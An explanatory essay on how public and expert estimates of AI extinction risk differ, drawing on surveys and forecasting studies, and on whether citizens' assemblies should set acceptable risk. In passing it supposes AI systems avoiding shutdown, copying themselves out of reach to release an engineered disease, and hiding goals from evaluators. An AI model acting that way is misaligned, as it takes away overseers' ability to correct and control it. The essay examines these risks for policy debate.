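Half of the American public puts the risk at 15% or more, but the most common answer is 1%. Opinion is too divided for either figure to describe a typical American, though a campaigner could truthfully cite the first and a sceptic the second. The researchers' answers were similarly lopsided, and a few very high estimates raised their mean to about three times the median of 5%.

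The gap between the public median of 15% and the expert median of 5% may be larger than it looks, because the AI researchers' questions counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should have raised their answers. Forecasters who are not AI researchers have also given low figures. A 2022 tournament took 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, through what Hadshar describes as a four-stage deliberative process. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert then put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, yet they are well below the median American's estimate for AI alone.

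The public's estimate is less stable than the experts'. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. That is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Answers were much lower when respondents first saw examples of the odds of very unlikely events. The examples may have helped respondents express a belief they already held, since many people have no feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. They may also have led respondents to think a tiny number was the right kind of answer. The Harvard audience's answers would not have shown any such effect, because the lowest range they could choose was "under 5%".

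Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. A 2023 YouGov poll offered a list and let people pick up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
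| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the first survey, which had no list, named three causes, while those in the second picked about two on average from a list. The percentage naming AI should therefore have been higher in the first survey, as it was for climate change and pandemics, but it was about half the percentage in the second. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction from AI until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but feel it is too foolish to write down unless they see it on a list. The year between the surveys is a less likely explanation, since AI was in the news almost constantly in 2024.

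Neither survey shows how probable people thought any of these causes was. A person could put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% and still leave it out because nuclear war, climate change and pandemics seemed worse.

### What each group expected in 2026

In the most recent comparison, the public gave a lower estimate of risk than experts did, reversing the usual pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts, made between May 19 and June 10, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

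The public was much less worried than the experts about an accident on this scale, contrary to the usual complaint that the public exaggerates the dangers of AI. There was some sign of this in the 2023 German survey, where the public thought criminal misuse less likely than the experts did. People who picture AI danger as a machine uprising may overlook cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, the events forecasters most often had in mind. Experts also know more ways a power grid can fail.

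Extinction would kill more than 50 people, so anyone's estimate for the smaller event must be at least as high as their estimate for extinction. The public's median estimates are fairly close, at 35% for a major accident by 2050 and about 15% for extinction by 2100. The experts' medians are 62% for the accident and 5% for extinction or disempowerment in the 2023 survey. These figures come from different samples and years, so the exact ratios don't matter, but experts seem to distinguish much more sharply between a disaster and the end of humanity. A deliberation could usefully spend an hour on that distinction, because anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop an AI system after the first disaster.

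The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years because of AI. With the present population, that would be over 800 million deaths. It falls short of extinction, but it is far more extreme than anything the citizens' panels discussed. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI stays a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks:

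| Median expert's estimate | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely for both 2050 and 2100. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that this is because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before so many people died. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

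The fivefold difference reflects different facts about the two worlds, not a framing effect. It shows how much a single number for "the risk from AI" depends on an assumption that most polls leave unstated. An expert who answers 2% and a member of the public who answers 10% might disagree only about how capable AI will be in 2030. The institute's summary gives only the experts' estimates for this catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the public would also lower its estimate if told to assume that AI remains an assistant. Pollsters could find out by adding that assumption for a random half of their respondents.

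## What expert estimates can settle and what citizens should decide

How much weight an expert estimate deserves depends on the evidence behind it. A resident who thinks a dam is ten times as dangerous as the engineer's records suggest needs a good reason. AI researchers have no such records for extinction, so someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% when the median expert estimate is 2% isn't mistaken merely because the numbers differ.

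The 169 experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk also made shorter-term predictions, which give limited evidence about how far to trust their long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason not to treat either group's long-range estimate as a correction to everyone else's. It doesn't show that the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction by 2100 is too low, since AI can improve faster than expected without causing extinction.

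A lay judgement can be wrong, for instance if it rates extinction from AI as more likely than a smaller AI disaster. But a person who accepts an expert's risk estimate of 2% and says that a 2% risk is far too high to accept has made no factual error. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone better at judging which risks are acceptable.

### Eight weeks of argument

Even if experts can't measure the probability of extinction, they might be able to agree on an estimate by debating it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people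 are alive or the world economy is tiny.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most and would usually be known by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate contributed little to this narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

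Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as avoiding being switched off. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

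An example from the project helps to explain why a single answer settles so little. A concerned participant who starts at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her average estimate must stay where it was:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The event that would reassure her is one she doesn't expect, so she will probably end up slightly more worried.

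The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mostly about longer-term questions. They differed on when AI would far surpass humans in all relevant fields, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by thinking of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

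The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Part of the original disagreement therefore seems to be about timing, though the longer period and the wider range of harms make it hard to tell how much.

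The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two medians therefore don't show how common either view is among experts. But well-informed people can argue for weeks and still give estimates that differ more than a hundredfold, so organisers of a citizens' assembly shouldn't expect a better briefing to produce agreement on a number.

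Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but the geometric average, which treats each doubling as an equal step, is about 1.5%. With 8 billion people alive, that difference amounts to roughly 680 million expected deaths.

Some sceptics thought the exact probability mattered less than this suggests. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. If they are right, people can agree about what to do even if they disagree widely about the probability.

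### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in what guests said on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

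The models then compared different speakers' optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and noted where the premises conflicted. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and points out that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

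Koçak and colleagues were most interested in root disagreements, those that don't depend on another disagreement:

| Premises about existential risk | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and only one in nine is about values. Values appeared to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of those arguments to rule out chance.

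These figures leave citizens more to decide than it may seem. Nearly everyone thinks extinction is terrible, so a conversation about whether it will happen rarely brings out disagreements about values. But LeCun and Yampolskiy might still disagree about whether to accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for curing cancer ten years sooner. The institute's project has the same limitation, because it asked participants to estimate probabilities but not to say how much risk they would accept.

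The podcast's guests are also mostly experts or people close to the field, and they often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it is weaker evidence of how well the models classified the disagreements.

### Conditions before worst outcomes

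Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large research databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 results, or 188 papers after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and noted how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and what material and social conditions the future it described would require.

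Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a competitor to humans and draw broad conclusions from its results in games and tests. A considerable number assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware. Calculations of dates and probabilities are common, and the researchers think these make speculation look precise. Almost no paper discusses the chips, investment, owners and regulators on which advanced AI depends. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that resource shortages and the laws of physics will eventually slow progress.

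They advise paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions that any such future would require. They suggest checking a scenario with questions such as whether it relies on machine consciousness, whether it accounts for who owns the infrastructure, and whether its authors would gain from the attention.

A citizens' assembly could apply this advice to the scenario in which AI systems copy themselves out of reach and release an engineered disease. Members could ask who pays for the computers that run the copies, why nobody cuts the power, and who gave an AI system access to a laboratory that can make pathogens. Each answer describes a precondition for the disaster and suggests someone who could prevent it, so the questions are useful both to people who fear the scenario and to people who doubt it. The scenario becomes more believable if the questions have plausible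 answers.

Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" and not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritize. Their review doesn't support a claim that strong. A conclusion can be true even when journal articles argue for it badly, and the researchers acknowledge that their databases don't cover every publication or view in the field. An AI system also doesn't need to be conscious to resist control.

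It can also make sense to act on a risk before anyone can measure it. A school that receives a bomb threat evacuates first and investigates afterwards. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low, so anyone who dismisses the warnings of leading researchers needs to be very certain. It criticises *Nature* for dismissing such warnings as fearmongering without the expertise to justify that certainty.

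But the minimum probability for taking a risk seriously can't be zero. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for their wallet. Anyone who simply multiplies probability by value has to accept, because the reward is so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* therefore calls for a defensible lower limit on the probability, and for a comparison with other risks whose expected losses are at least as large.

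The bar should also depend on how much people give up by taking the precaution. The school can empty its building for a morning, but it can't close for good after every threatening call. Even the sceptics' 0.12% corresponds to an expected loss of 9.6 million lives, and many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. A risk that large easily justifies safety tests. Whether it justifies stopping AI development depends on how much good the world would give up.

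### Who should set the acceptable risk

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to a few executives and officials currently making this choice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's agency. Austin argues that nobody elected Altman to decide this, and that most people would refuse the trade. The first point is stronger than the second. In the poll Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, but that result doesn't show what risk they would accept afterwards.

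Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make the fullest case for giving citizens a say. They argue that researchers' values are hidden in the definition of existential risk. Under one influential definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. People who want technology to overcome the limits of human biology may therefore see delaying it as a risk, while others see accelerating it as one. Cremer and Kemp want scientists to study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics. They also want assemblies to consider policies before the wider public approves them.

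Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for involving the public: everyone has a stake in humanity's future, diverse groups make better decisions, and voters are unlikely to tolerate plans that might kill many of them. The first seems the strongest. The evidence on diversity comes partly from models of groups solving a problem together, and it is unclear how well it applies to estimating a probability that nobody can check. Voters' caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp note that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power, and a country that rejects it may burn more coal and lose more lives.

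Landemore (2026) applies the democratic case to the speed of AI development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development should slow, but each company and each government fears doing so alone. Landemore compares this to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare.

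Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, a country does better by slowing down when

10p > 4, so p > 40%

Each country needs only enough confidence in the other and doesn't have to be forced, so Landemore calls for independent verification and a witness that all sides trust. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

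Landemore's proposal works only if a lead in the race is worth less than a shared slowdown. A government that values the lead at 12 will race even if it is sure that its rival will slow down. A government is more likely to value the lead that highly if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% than at 20%. The proposal therefore depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which the sceptics and the concerned participants couldn't settle.

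Xiyue would give assemblies a narrower job. Experts are better suited to finding out what has gone wrong in an AI system, because this requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. An assembly can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they kept to those limits. If an AI system began copying itself, for example, engineers would trace the copies, and assembly members would already have decided whether officials could shut down a data centre that hospitals rely on.

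### Whether to delay a system for a year

Suppose a company has built an AI system that is far better at medical research than any before it. The government must decide whether to delay its release for a year while evaluators look for hidden goals. Suppose also that the delay would cost 500,000 lives because cures would arrive later. If we count only people alive today, and count them equally, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

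500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 16,000

A sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.12% would support the delay if it removed about 5% of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would support it if it removed about 0.03% of it. They could easily agree to the delay, but the sceptic might also support it while the more worried person opposes it. This could happen if the sceptic expects a year of testing to catch most problems and the worried person thinks it would never reveal a well-hidden goal.

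Experts are the right people to estimate how many lives the cures would save, what the tests can detect and whether a rival would release a similar system first. They have no special authority over the decision to count only living people, and to count them equally. A member who also counts 100 trillion future people would lower the threshold to about 1 in 200 million. A member who thinks people who are already ill have a stronger claim, and counts each of them ten times, would raise it to 1 in 1,600.

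Some questions need both expert estimates and citizens' judgment. The evaluators may finish the year without finding a hidden goal or being able to rule one out. Whether that is good enough depends on which mistake would be worse, releasing a dangerous system or holding back a safe one. Criminal courts demand strong proof for a similar reason, because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Evaluators can estimate how often their tests miss a hidden goal, and citizens can say how many misses are tolerable.

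Expert forecasts also depend on what citizens do. Some concerned participants in the institute's project lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to take an interest. An expert who tells an assembly that the risk is 5% has therefore already guessed how governments will respond. Members should ask for two estimates, one with the delay and one without.

A maximum acceptable probability wouldn't be enough either, because members would also have to say what should happen when experts disagree. With a maximum of 1%, the government could release the system if it believed the sceptics, but not if it believed the concerned group. Members could decide, for instance, that the delay goes ahead if a quarter of independent evaluators put the risk above 1%. Citizens can reasonably choose such a rule because it expresses how cautious they want to be.

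### Speed, agendas and legitimacy

Companies may release several new models in the time it takes to organise an assembly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a process with three tiers that run at different speeds. AI models would first consult huge numbers of people and, within months, draft a short statement of what those people want from AI and what it must never do. People from around the world would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could replace the earlier text.

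Participants in the first tier talk to an AI model instead of one another, which makes it fast but closer to a very large survey than to deliberation. For an urgent decision such as the one-year delay, Xiyue's answer seems better. An assembly can agree in spring on a rule that applies to a system a company finishes in autumn, provided members foresaw roughly what such a system could do.

Control of the agenda is a harder problem for Landemore's plan. The consultation would begin on the platforms of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta because each already reaches about a billion people. These companies would therefore control the models used to ask questions and summarise answers in a consultation about their own products. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person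 in international surveys. The proposed remedies include using several models, reporting results by region and letting people correct the drafts. These would probably catch some distortions, but Landemore acknowledges that a few companies would still control the models.

An ordinary assembly can protect itself more simply. Its members should have the right to add questions and choose some of the experts, because past organisers have sometimes excluded the most basic question. Members could also ask every speaker about financial and political interests, as Bareis and colleagues suggest, including speakers who work for AI companies and those who campaign against them.

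Nobody elected the members of an assembly either, so Austin's complaint about Altman could apply to them. The complaint is weaker in their case because a lottery gives everyone a similar chance of selection and most members won't own a stake in an AI company. Approval by the wider public, which Cremer and Kemp recommend, is a better safeguard. But if 60% of a country's voters accept a 1% risk of extinction in a referendum, they still impose it on the other 40% and on everyone abroad.

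Landemore's global assembly would give people abroad a voice, but the first drafts might represent them poorly. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected this. The comparison is weak for extreme futures, because nobody could correct a decision that led to extinction.

A global text would also lack enforcement. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces that declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to shared safety research or to chips. Landemore admits that many governments violate the declaration every day.

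Public participation may also change nothing. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract plenty of participation without giving people real influence. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views on AI, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. A government can reduce this risk by promising, before an assembly meets, to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. If the assembly were deciding on the one-year delay, the government would also have to stop the company from releasing the system in the meantime.
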